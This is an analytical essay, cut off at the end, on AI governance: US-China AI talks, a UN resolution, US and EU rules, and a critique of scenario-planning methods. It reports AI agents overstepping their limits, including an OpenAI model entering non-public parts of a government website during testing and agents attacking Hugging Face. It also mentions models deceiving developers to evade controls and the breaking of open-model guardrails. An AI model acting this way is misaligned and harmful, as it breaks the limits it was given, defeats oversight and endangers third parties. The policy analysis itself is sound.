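American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but did not hold a second round of talks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in 2026, when negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two presidents met, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the subject in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed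 forces.

The two governments gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to prefer "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference would matter if one side later argued that an incident fell outside the dialogue's scope because the system involved wasn't advanced enough.

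#### What the channel leaves open

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. Each government would also be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

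A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information.

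Earlier agreements show that governments can settle such details quickly. The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the equipment and the cable routes, and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to give notice when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. It also lists what the notice must contain and requires each party to name a contact point.

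A similar rule for AI could require an alert whenever a system enters computers in the other country against its operator's instructions, even if it does no damage. OpenAI said that one of its models did something comparable in June 2026, when it entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during internal training and testing. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for American espionage.

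The channel also depends on companies telling their own governments what has happened. OpenAI took four days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents, and Washington couldn't have warned anyone during that time. Attackers may move faster than that. Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the Security Council in November that the median time between the discovery of a security flaw and a working attack had fallen below 24 hours.

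A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel between technical staff might be more reliable, because technical staff could exchange routine alerts without waiting for political approval.

#### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day they and Putin issued the declaration on nuclear war. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks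 and keep AI under human control.

No written statement from the meeting contained the agreement on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The new agreement is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published the earlier one. The new agreement also leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless clear limits define which decisions people must make.

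It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the governments had announced no other date by 17 November. VOA describes an understanding between the presidents but does not mention a meeting of officials. If the presidents' conversation was the dialogue, it produced no public decision on who staffs the channel or what triggers an alert.

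### Russia's resolution

On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's two AI bodies. The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

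The UN committee approved the draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the abstentions. Sputnik and other Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher figure is probably right because it brings the number of states taking part to 183, in line with the committee's votes on sand and dust storms (183) and trade (184). With 42 abstentions, the total would be 178. However, the trade vote also had 47 abstentions, so the figure may have been copied from it by mistake. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. Even if adopted, it would not be binding.

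Brazil, China and India voted for the draft. Cuba said developing countries needed a real part in building the technology and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence another UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes.

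The vote is a poor measure of support for international rules. The European Union and Norway opposed the Russian draft, although two months earlier both had called for an institution with far greater powers. Some of the draft's supporters, including China, had not signed that call. It is more worrying that governments had created the two bodies by consensus in 2025 but were now dividing into blocs over a text that would give those bodies no new powers. The UN would find it much harder to agree on inspections.

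### A voluntary accord and binding laws

The United States rejects global control of AI but has asked its companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not enforceable in court.

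Some governments have already passed binding laws. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

| Instrument | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | None |
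| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Publish a safety policy, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

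A company with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The state fines are too small to worry the largest developers much, although a public lawsuit might. The accord calls for an external auditor, which California's law doesn't require. The value of the audit depends largely on who chooses the auditor and whether anyone else can read the report.

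The legal definitions of an incident also show how hard it will be to write one for the channel with China. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report the incident. California also allows 15 days for most reports, so a government that relied on them could learn of an incident too late to give Beijing much warning.

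State AI laws may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, arguing that companies need a single national policy. If those challenges succeed before Congress passes its own law, the voluntary accord would be the main American rule specific to frontier AI.

### Move first or wait

The countries that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call can write rules without the two leading powers and risk having little effect, or wait for them and risk having no rules when a crisis comes.

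The case for moving first is that institutions take years to build. A group of willing countries could agree on tests, train inspectors and learn from mistakes. After a serious accident, the United States and China might adopt a working system more readily than they would design one during the crisis. Balakrishnan told the Assembly that cooperation had to begin now. The group can also offer companies a large market, since the European Union alone has about 450 million people.

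Suppose a developer earns 20 per cent of its revenue in countries that require independent tests, and the tests cost 1 per cent of its revenue. It will accept the tests to keep those customers. But if the tests take three months, it can sell the model everywhere else while it waits. The delay costs it at most a quarter of a year's sales in the countries that require tests, or 5 per cent of its annual revenue. People elsewhere can use the model from the first day, and the harm it causes can cross borders. So these countries can probably get models tested, but they can't keep a dangerous one out of use, and they have even less influence over what a company does with a model it never sells.

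The signatories have reasons to wait. Most have no frontier AI developer, so their own restraint would add almost nothing to global safety. An agreement that excluded both the United States and China might also harden their opposition. Finland and Norway depend on American protection against Russia, which limits how hard they can press Washington. The United States has already threatened tariffs over European rules for technology companies.

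Copying the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold for entry into force would not work well as a way to bring the leading countries into an AI treaty from the start. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. A treaty that needed countries with two-thirds of that computing power could not take effect until the United States joined.

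Incident reporting is probably the best place for the middle powers to begin, because it would be useful even with few members. They could agree on what counts as an incident, require companies that sell to them to report incidents anywhere in the world, and share the reports with each other. Washington and Beijing could use the same definitions in their own channel without joining the agreement. Rules on training, by contrast, would do little good until the United States or China accepted them.

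The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments on shared priorities for governing AI. The signatories could use the meeting to propose a common definition of an incident. If the consultations require consensus, the United States could keep the definition out of the final text, but it couldn't stop the others from using it.

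## How governance scenarios are built and how earlier ones fared

A government deciding whether to write AI rules now or wait for the United States and China to act can't know what the world will be like when those rules matter most. Planners can make forecasts, write scenarios or work back from a goal. People often confuse these methods and then criticise one for not doing what another is meant to do.

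### Forecasts, scenarios and backcasts

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 30 per cent chance that the United States and China will sign a binding agreement on AI by 2035. Anyone can check the outcome in 2035, but one result proves little about the forecaster, because things with a 30 per cent chance happen fairly often. With hundreds of forecasts, we can see whether the events rated at 30 per cent happened about 30 per cent of the time.

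A scenario describes one possible future, usually without giving its probability. Planners write several and ask whether a policy would work in each. They might ask whether an inspection agreement would survive a war over Taiwan, which can be useful to know even if the war is unlikely.

Backcasting starts from a future the planner has chosen and works back to find what would have to happen first, and by when. The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 in work on energy policy. Suppose a government wants most large data centres to use chips that count their own computation by 2040. Ansari cites estimates that developing the chips and getting enough of them into use would take five and a half to eight years. Chip-makers would therefore have to start between the beginning of 2032 and mid-2034. Planners can use a backcast to learn that a goal is already out of reach, but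 not to predict whether anyone will pursue it.

### UNIDIR's five worlds of 2045

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote five scenarios of international security in 2045, the year of the UN's hundredth anniversary. Grand-Clément's *International Security in 2045* describes the method in enough detail for outsiders to check it.

UNIDIR began by recruiting 15 core experts and seven others who joined for some steps. They included specialists in health, economics and climate as well as disarmament. Thirteen of the 22 came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, and only one each came from Africa and Latin America.

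The team then listed 73 factors that might shape the world, including urbanisation and access to nuclear technology. It worded them neutrally, such as "social cohesion" instead of "low social cohesion".

To shorten the list, each expert rated how strongly every factor influenced every other, from 0 for no impact to 3 for a strong and direct one. With 73 factors, that meant 5,256 ratings (73 × 72). On more than 2,200 of them, at least one expert chose 0 and another chose 3. A workshop discussed the 14 most evenly split cases, and the project team settled the rest, sometimes after consulting individual experts. Software then ranked the factors by influence. The team merged some similar ones, kept the 14 strongest and let the experts vote on another 17, which added six for a total of 20.

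Next, the team wrote up to five "projections" for each factor, meaning different ways it could turn out. For the governance of new technology there were four:

- no new rules and no new weapons
- new rules that prevent weapons
- new rules, but states build the weapons anyway
- no new rules and more weapons.

The team gave the projections no probabilities and excluded wild cards, which are improbable events with large effects.

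The experts then rated how logically compatible each pair of projections was, from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent). The published lists contain 76 projections, which make about 2,700 pairs and about 290 billion possible worlds. Software searched for the most consistent combinations and grouped similar ones into five clusters. The team then wrote a story around each cluster.

| Scenario | The world in 2045 | New technology and weapons |
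|---|---|---|
| War and Peace | Two hostile blocs fight through proxies | No new rules; states turn new technologies into weapons |
| Waiting for Godot | Private actors matter more than states | No new rules, but almost no new weapons |
| Paradise Lost | Great powers fight each other directly and the rules-based order has collapsed | No rules; states turn new technologies into weapons |
| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several wary spheres of influence, each with its own laws | New rules, but states build the weapons anyway |
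| A Modern Utopia | States cooperate and settle most disputes peacefully | New rules prevent new weapons |

*Fragmented Fault Lines* is probably the most useful of these to someone drafting a treaty, because it distinguishes having rules from exercising restraint. *A Modern Utopia* is the least convincing. It credits the change to a generation of leaders born in the 2010s and early 2020s, who saw in the early 2030s that the world was in decline. The oldest would have been in their early twenties then and only 35 in 2045. The experts had checked whether each world was internally consistent, but not whether it could develop from present conditions.

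The scoring also looks more precise than it was. Grand-Clément estimates that the process took each expert about 28 hours over seven months. Even if an expert had spent all that time on the two scoring exercises, they would have had less than 13 seconds for each pair. Experts could leave a rating blank, which reduced the work but left some pairs with few opinions.

UNIDIR used workshops and interviews to work out what the finished stories implied for policy. In the main report, *International Security in 2045*, Grand-Clément (2023) lists 18 threats under seven themes, with possible actions for each. To deal with divisions between states, for instance, governments could keep existing forums open, build coalitions around shared incentives and reconsider the consensus rule. She offers these ideas for discussion, not as recommendations. Some, such as keeping the UN impartial and improving its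 communications, would be sensible in almost any future, so it is hard to tell what the scenarios added. The suggestion about consensus is more specific, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have since given governments another reason to consider it.

### Two-axis grids

A two-axis grid is much quicker to make. Planners choose the two uncertainties that matter most, give each two extreme outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations.

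*The Future of Data Governance*, by the UN's innovation unit, UN Global Pulse, uses this method to imagine 2050. The unit surveyed more than 200 experts in September 2022, drew two questions from their answers, and tested the results with about 30 futures researchers in Dubai the next month.

| | AI is beyond human control | People still understand AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies control the data | Techno-utilitarianism | The devil's bargain |
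| Individuals control the data | Riding the waves | Enhanced lives |

In the techno-utilitarianism scenario, a few giant AI systems run the planet and have ended climate change and war, but democracy no longer exists. In the devil's bargain scenario, people give companies their data in exchange for basic needs, and global institutions dissolve. The unit also made a three-hour board game in which players act as a company head, a government, an international organisation or a citizen.

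A grid is easy to remember, but it leaves out whatever the planners didn't put on an axis. In this one, the data belong either to companies or to individuals, so no corner describes a world in which governments hold them. That omission matters for a study of governance because state control of citizens' data is already a familiar possibility.

The axes also determine what a grid can test. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, built four scenarios of AI governance with safety and responsibility on one axis, and inclusion and access on the other. One scenario achieves both, one achieves neither, and the other two each achieve one at the expense of the other. Because these axes are goals, the best and worst corners are obvious before anyone writes the scenarios. Such a grid can start a useful argument about how much access a government should give up for safety. But it can't show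 whether a policy would survive events outside the government's control, because the axes measure how well governance has gone.

### Archetypes

Planners using archetypes start with a standard set of plots and adapt them to the subject. The futures researcher Jim Dator argued that most stories about the future fit one of four patterns: continued growth, collapse, a disciplined society, or transformation. The United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* cites his work as the basis for the four scenarios in the first UN Global Risk Report, which run to 2050.

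The United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries about 28 risks, then wrote one story for each of four levels of international cooperation.

| Scenario | Cooperation | Main shock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Ice shelves collapse and seas rise | Famine, mass migration and strife |
| Status quo | Unchanged | A fake video shows a country preparing to attack an ally | Mistrust, and separate national networks |
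| Progress | Improved | A new pandemic | Governments limit the damage, but rich countries benefit most |
| Breakthrough | Strong | A worldwide cyber failure | Governments and companies fix it within hours |

The team added knock-on effects from the survey and a few outlying events, then used a computer model of 188 countries to strengthen the stories.

Both the level of cooperation and the shock change from one story to the next, so a reader can't tell how much each contributes to the outcome. The breakdown world might be terrible because governments stopped cooperating or because the ice shelves collapsed. To separate their effects, the team would have needed to combine all four levels of cooperation with all four shocks, making 16 stories instead of four.

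The conclusion is also built into the scenarios, because survey respondents most often chose joint action by governments as the best response to risk, and the team then wrote stories in which more joint action produced better results. The stories illustrate that opinion vividly but aren't further evidence for it. Still, archetypes force planners to consider collapse, which an official body might otherwise prefer to leave out.

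### Morphological analysis, worked through

Morphological analysis can handle more factors than a grid. Planners list the possible values of each factor, form every combination and discard those whose values contradict each other. Here is a small example with five factors.

| Factor | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Stalls | Continues steadily | Speeds up |
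| US–China relations | Hostile | Wary | Cooperative |
| Who can build the most advanced AI | One country | A few countries | Almost anyone |
| Rules | Voluntary | Binding on some major developers' states | Binding on all of them |
| Checks | Companies' own reports | National regulators | International inspectors with a legal right of entry |

Each of the five factors can take any of three values, so there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Checking pairs of values is enough, and is less tedious than reading every combination. Five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 judgements.

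Voluntary rules contradict inspectors with a legal right of entry. The other three factors can each take three values, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations contain this contradiction. Removing them leaves 216 of the 243. The list shrinks quickly as planners find more contradictions. If they struck out a fifth of the 90 pairs of values at random, about 23 combinations would survive on average.

A single mistaken judgment can also remove many scenarios. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, during the Cold War, but a planner might think that hostile relations rule out limits binding on every major power and delete another 27 combinations. Those would be among the scenarios a treaty drafter most needs to consider.

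The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method for its scenarios of advanced AI. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. For example, it dropped public backlash because it was a cause of other factors, and job losses because they were a consequence of them. Each remaining factor was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

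Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG judged pairs and triplets of answers and threw out combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It then grouped the rest into about ten stories, without assigning them probabilities. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts, and CFG changed some of the stories in response.

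One of the pairs CFG rejected was an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments without AI that speeds up research. CFG argued that governments wouldn't make AI such a high national security priority until it was speeding up research. Rejecting this pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. The argument is doubtful, because governments can race towards a technology they only expect to work. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, months before anyone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction.

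CFG acknowledges that people judge plausibility differently, and it used the outside experts partly to catch its own mistakes. Even so, the arithmetic only ensures that planners start with every combination of the factors they chose, and people still decide which combinations to discard.

### Two looks back from after 2025

Some older scenarios have now reached their target dates and can be compared with events. The comparison can show whether a set of scenarios covered the kind of world that arrived, and which assumptions its writers never questioned. It is slightly unfair, since the writers didn't claim to predict anything and the scenarios in a set contradict each other.

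The Millennium Project's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012) reprints four stories that the project, an international network of futures researchers, wrote in 2003. In one, science advances faster than government and may be developing a mind of its own. In another, a lone fanatic kills 25 million people with a modified virus, and governments finally impose controls. The third is the memoir of a campaigner against reckless science. The fourth begins with scientists persuading a world summit to let them regulate themselves and ends in a public backlash.

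*The Future of Weaponized Unmanned Systems* (Asano, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2015) presents two scenarios for armed drones and similar weapons in 2025. It was written by seven members of Global Governance Futures, a programme for young professionals from Germany, China, Japan, India and the United States. In the first scenario, the United States and Britain block a treaty because they rely on the weapons to fight terrorists. In the second, terrorists hijack several countries' drones, and the shared threat leads the major powers to agree on a treaty.

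| Claim | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The world has 7.8 billion people in 2025 | Millennium Project | Close: the UN estimates about 8.2 billion |
| Nearly 70 per cent of people use a new virtual-reality network | Millennium Project | Partly right: about three-quarters used the internet, but few through virtual reality |
| Researchers build computers that they claim reason better than people | Millennium Project | Partly right: in 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
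| About 56 per cent of cars run on hydrogen, electricity or natural gas | Millennium Project | Wrong: well under a tenth did |
| Solar power satellites and space elevators are in use | Millennium Project | Wrong: neither exists |
| One attacker kills 25 million people in 2021 | Millennium Project | Wrong, though the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic |
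| Attackers put explosives on small commercial drones | Asano and colleagues | Right: Islamic State did so in Iraq by 2017 |
| No effective global agreement on armed unmanned systems exists by 2025 | Asano and colleagues, first story | Right |
| India leads the push for limits while the United States resists | Asano and colleagues, first story | Half right: the United States opposed a treaty, but India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 |
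| Ten countries sign a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons in 2020, and a treaty takes effect in December 2025 | Asano and colleagues, second story | Wrong: states had agreed neither |

The Millennium Project forecast population more accurately than technology. Most of the people who would be alive in 2025 had already been born by 2003, and birth and death rates usually change slowly. A space elevator, by contrast, depends on engineers solving problems they may never solve. The project did foresee that people would come to rely on software agents, and that it could become unclear who was giving the instructions.

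Three of the four stories assume that a powerful international body for science exists by 2025. One such body advises the UN Security Council on when to stop dangerous research, and another can indict scientists. In the fourth story, governments hold world conferences on whether to create one. No such body exists, and governments have spent years disagreeing about much weaker institutions. In 2026 the United States voted against appointing even an advisory panel on AI.

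The stories also covered lone attackers, terrorists and careless scientists much more than rivalry between great powers. In the first story, the United States, China and Russia jointly fund a vast programme of brain research. But by 2025 the United States was restricting sales of AI chips to China, and Russia had been fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for three years.

Asano and colleagues came closer on diplomacy, since there was no treaty, as in their first story. Their second story didn't happen, but it is still useful because it spells out the conditions for a treaty. Russia and China had to feel as threatened by hijacked drones as the United States did, and companies had to accept limits that protected their civilian sales. A diplomat could have used that list to see how far away a treaty was.

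But both stories missed the biggest change in their subject. Most of their incidents involve advanced military drones that malfunction or that an enemy takes over. Ukraine and Russia instead fought with small, cheap drones, and Ukraine alone made millions of them in 2024. Jamming then gave both armies a reason to make their drones more autonomous. Asano and colleagues wrote while Islamic State was seizing cities and American drone strikes were constantly in the news, and their group had no Russian member. Their first story even includes Russia among the countries pressing for a treaty.

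Their list of 15 crucial factors also reduced the range they could cover, because four of the factors have the same outcome in both stories. One of these is enforceability, which they describe as certain, so neither story allows for a treaty that states sign and then break.

### Vivid stories, shared blind spots and missing shocks

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, but people tend to judge it more likely. If a scenario has 20 independent parts and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional analysts at a forecasting congress to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated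 the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent, although the invasion and the suspension together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

Writing several stories doesn't solve this problem. Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts worked through scenarios in detail, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. An official who reads UNIDIR's five worlds might also conclude that each has about a one-in-five chance. The method doesn't support that, and the most likely future may well be a mixture that the software discarded.

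Adding experts helps less than it seems to, because they read the same news and tend to make similar errors. If their errors were unrelated, averaging 15 opinions would cut the typical error to 26 per cent of one expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 73 per cent, and with 200 experts to 71 per cent. Choosing experts who disagree is therefore more useful than adding more who think alike.

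Current events affected UNIDIR's choices too. Grand-Clément suspects that health care reached the final 20 factors because the experts were meeting at the end of the pandemic. They did the first round of scoring in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month. None of the final 20 factors is specifically about AI, though the original 73 included one on virtual reality and the metaverse.

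Leaving out wild cards makes a set of scenarios easier to defend but less useful in a crisis. UNIDIR excluded them by rule, while the UN risk team added outlying events separately. The second approach seems better because planners can add the same shock, such as a war that closes Taiwan's chip factories, to every scenario and see which policies fail, without building a new scenario for each shock.

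### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The favourable evidence comes mostly from small experiments. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which suggests that they had become less overconfident. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with more conventional planning tools in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). People who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and made better decisions in the exercise. But students working on a business case for a few hours are weak evidence of how scenarios would affect a foreign ministry that has to defend a treaty for 20 years.

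Shell's scenarios are the best-known success outside the laboratory. Grand-Clément notes that the oil company has used scenarios since the 1970s and that people credit them with anticipating changes in the energy market. Its planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. But Pierre Wack, who led the work, wrote the most famous account of it, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. Companies whose scenarios misled them also have less reason to publicise the fact.

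Governments would be even harder to study. They seldom record what they would have decided without a scenario exercise, and a treaty's results may take decades to appear. A practical test could ask two groups of officials to revise the same draft treaty, with only one group working through scenarios first. Outside reviewers would then judge the revised drafts without knowing which group produced each. This would show whether scenarios help officials find weaknesses in a treaty, but not whether the treaty would hold.

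## Comparing arrangements across scenarios to 2050

Scenarios can be used to identify arrangements that would work in only one kind of future, though nobody has shown that they lead governments to write better treaties. Several published sets of scenarios deal with AI or with the international order that would have to govern it. Many of their writers expect governments to accept strong institutions only after something has gone badly wrong.

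### What published scenarios imply

Samson, Kalash and colleagues (2024), in *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order*, describe five ways the international system could change: reform, replacement, rival blocs, disorder, and transformation after a global shock. They wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Even under reform, the mildest change, they see no apparent path to changing security institutions. France and Britain would be unlikely to help because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. Reformers would concentrate on economic bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and it might take a financial crisis to make anyone act. If the United States held back, a coalition of middle powers could lead, provided enough developing countries joined it.

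This conclusion should discourage anyone hoping that a general overhaul of the UN will produce an AI inspectorate. But it adds little evidence, because one of the scenario's starting assumptions was that security reform would remain stalled.

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) probably goes too far in claiming that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The Halabja attack helped bring about the chemical weapons inspectorate, but improved relations at the end of the Cold War, when Moscow became willing to admit foreign inspectors, mattered at least as much.

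*Four visions on the future of global governance, AI, and climate change*, a summary of a journal article by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes four possible worlds in 2045. In one, companies have replaced states as the main powers, emissions are high and AI development has no limits. In another, there is a world state, emissions are low and AI is tightly controlled. The other two both have medium emissions, but AI is restrained in the one with loose cooperation around shared norms and accelerates rapidly in the one with formal treaties and organisations. The last scenario is a reminder that treaties can promote a technology as well as restrict it, as aviation treaties do. The link between world government and low emissions was the writers' choice, not a finding.

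In the world-state story, a UN treaty also bans autonomous weapons in 2035, after crises that AI made possible. The Geneva expert group is due to report in 2028, which would leave seven years to negotiate and ratify such a treaty.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges the Centre for Future Generations' five futures by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. One of the five, "The Plateau", has two endings. In the first, AI progress stalls, people have time to adapt, and international protocols make the supply of biological materials safer. In the second, an American company releases the weights of a powerful model in late 2027, with guardrails meant to resist tampering. A research collective breaks the guardrails by December, and criminals then use unrestricted copies to attack small companies and city governments. The United States, the European Union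 and China hurriedly ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

A ban on open models a year earlier might have prevented this. But in "Big AI", another of the five futures, restrictions on open models help a handful of American companies become so powerful that, in one ending, even governments can't challenge them. Restricting open models could therefore prevent one disaster but contribute to another, unless governments also limit what the remaining companies can do.

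The timetable of "The Plateau" already looks wrong. In the scenario, general-purpose agents struggle with long-term planning in 2026, but that year about 700 of OpenAI's agents organised an attack on Hugging Face. The scenario's account of how models spread doesn't depend on the timetable.

#### Superintelligence by 2030

CIGI and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five futures the workshop considered, which they built from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier.

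| World in 2030 | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level and becomes easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but short of human level | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors control superintelligences | Extremely fast war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
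| One actor controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make it serve humanity |
| Nobody controls superintelligence | Extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone from building it |

Three of the five responses need cooperation between rivals, but the organisers chose futures that would illustrate neglected risks, so that proportion doesn't show how likely such cooperation is to be needed. The response to a single superintelligence is the least convincing. Once one government or company has such an advantage, other countries have little to bargain with, so they would have to agree on limits beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota do recommend checks at every level to stop a chief executive, a political faction or a country from taking sole control.

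If the leading powers won't cooperate yet, they want other governments to prepare agreements that those powers could join later.

#### Several disasters at once

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 article from Stanford University, covers the period to 2075. It combines 19 indicators, including economic growth and trade, with stories about climate collapse, world war, runaway AI, escaped synthetic biology and an economic boom that ends in ruin. In the model, the world recovers from a single catastrophe within 25 years, but may show no visible recovery in that time if several strike in quick succession around 2050. If three to five catastrophes occur together and interact even modestly, they put humanity on a path towards extinction.

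The individual shocks are surprisingly mild. In the model, a "high" impact is a 50 per cent change in a growth rate, and most shocks slow growth without reversing it. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year roughly doubles in 25 years. At 1.5 per cent it would still grow by 45 per cent and end up 31 per cent below its earlier path, a far milder outcome than that of a nuclear war. The extinction result therefore depends on how strongly the shocks multiply each other, which the article assumes. The model also leaves out deaths, as the article acknowledges.

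It is still sensible for governments to avoid arrangements in which one event could disable several protections. A war over Taiwan, for example, could close the channel between Washington and Beijing, end inspections of data centres and stop the exchange of disease data in the same week.

Callaghan (2018), in *Surviving a technological future*, argues that open scientific discovery, more than control, is the key to surviving the spread of dangerous technologies, and that progress requires dispersed power. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic supports this argument. Scientists in China and Australia published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled its vaccine design two days later. But openness helped because defenders could use the genome at once and attackers gained little from it. In the Centre for Future Generations' story of escaped models, attackers benefit first. Callaghan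 offers propositions for others to test, so his argument is best read as a reason to examine who benefits from each disclosure.

### Three arrangements in three worlds

None of these scenario sets compares the same arrangements in every world. Suppose governments are choosing between three ways to govern advanced AI: a universal treaty with its own inspectors; an agreement between the United States and China, with common standards that their allies adopt; or national rules, supported by a scientific panel and shared incident reports. The great powers might cooperate, the world might split into rival blocs, or the technology might spread so widely that many companies, countries and small groups can build or run dangerous systems.

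The comparison assumes that each arrangement was already working when the world in each scenario took shape. Whether governments could have agreed on it is a separate question.

#### If the great powers cooperate

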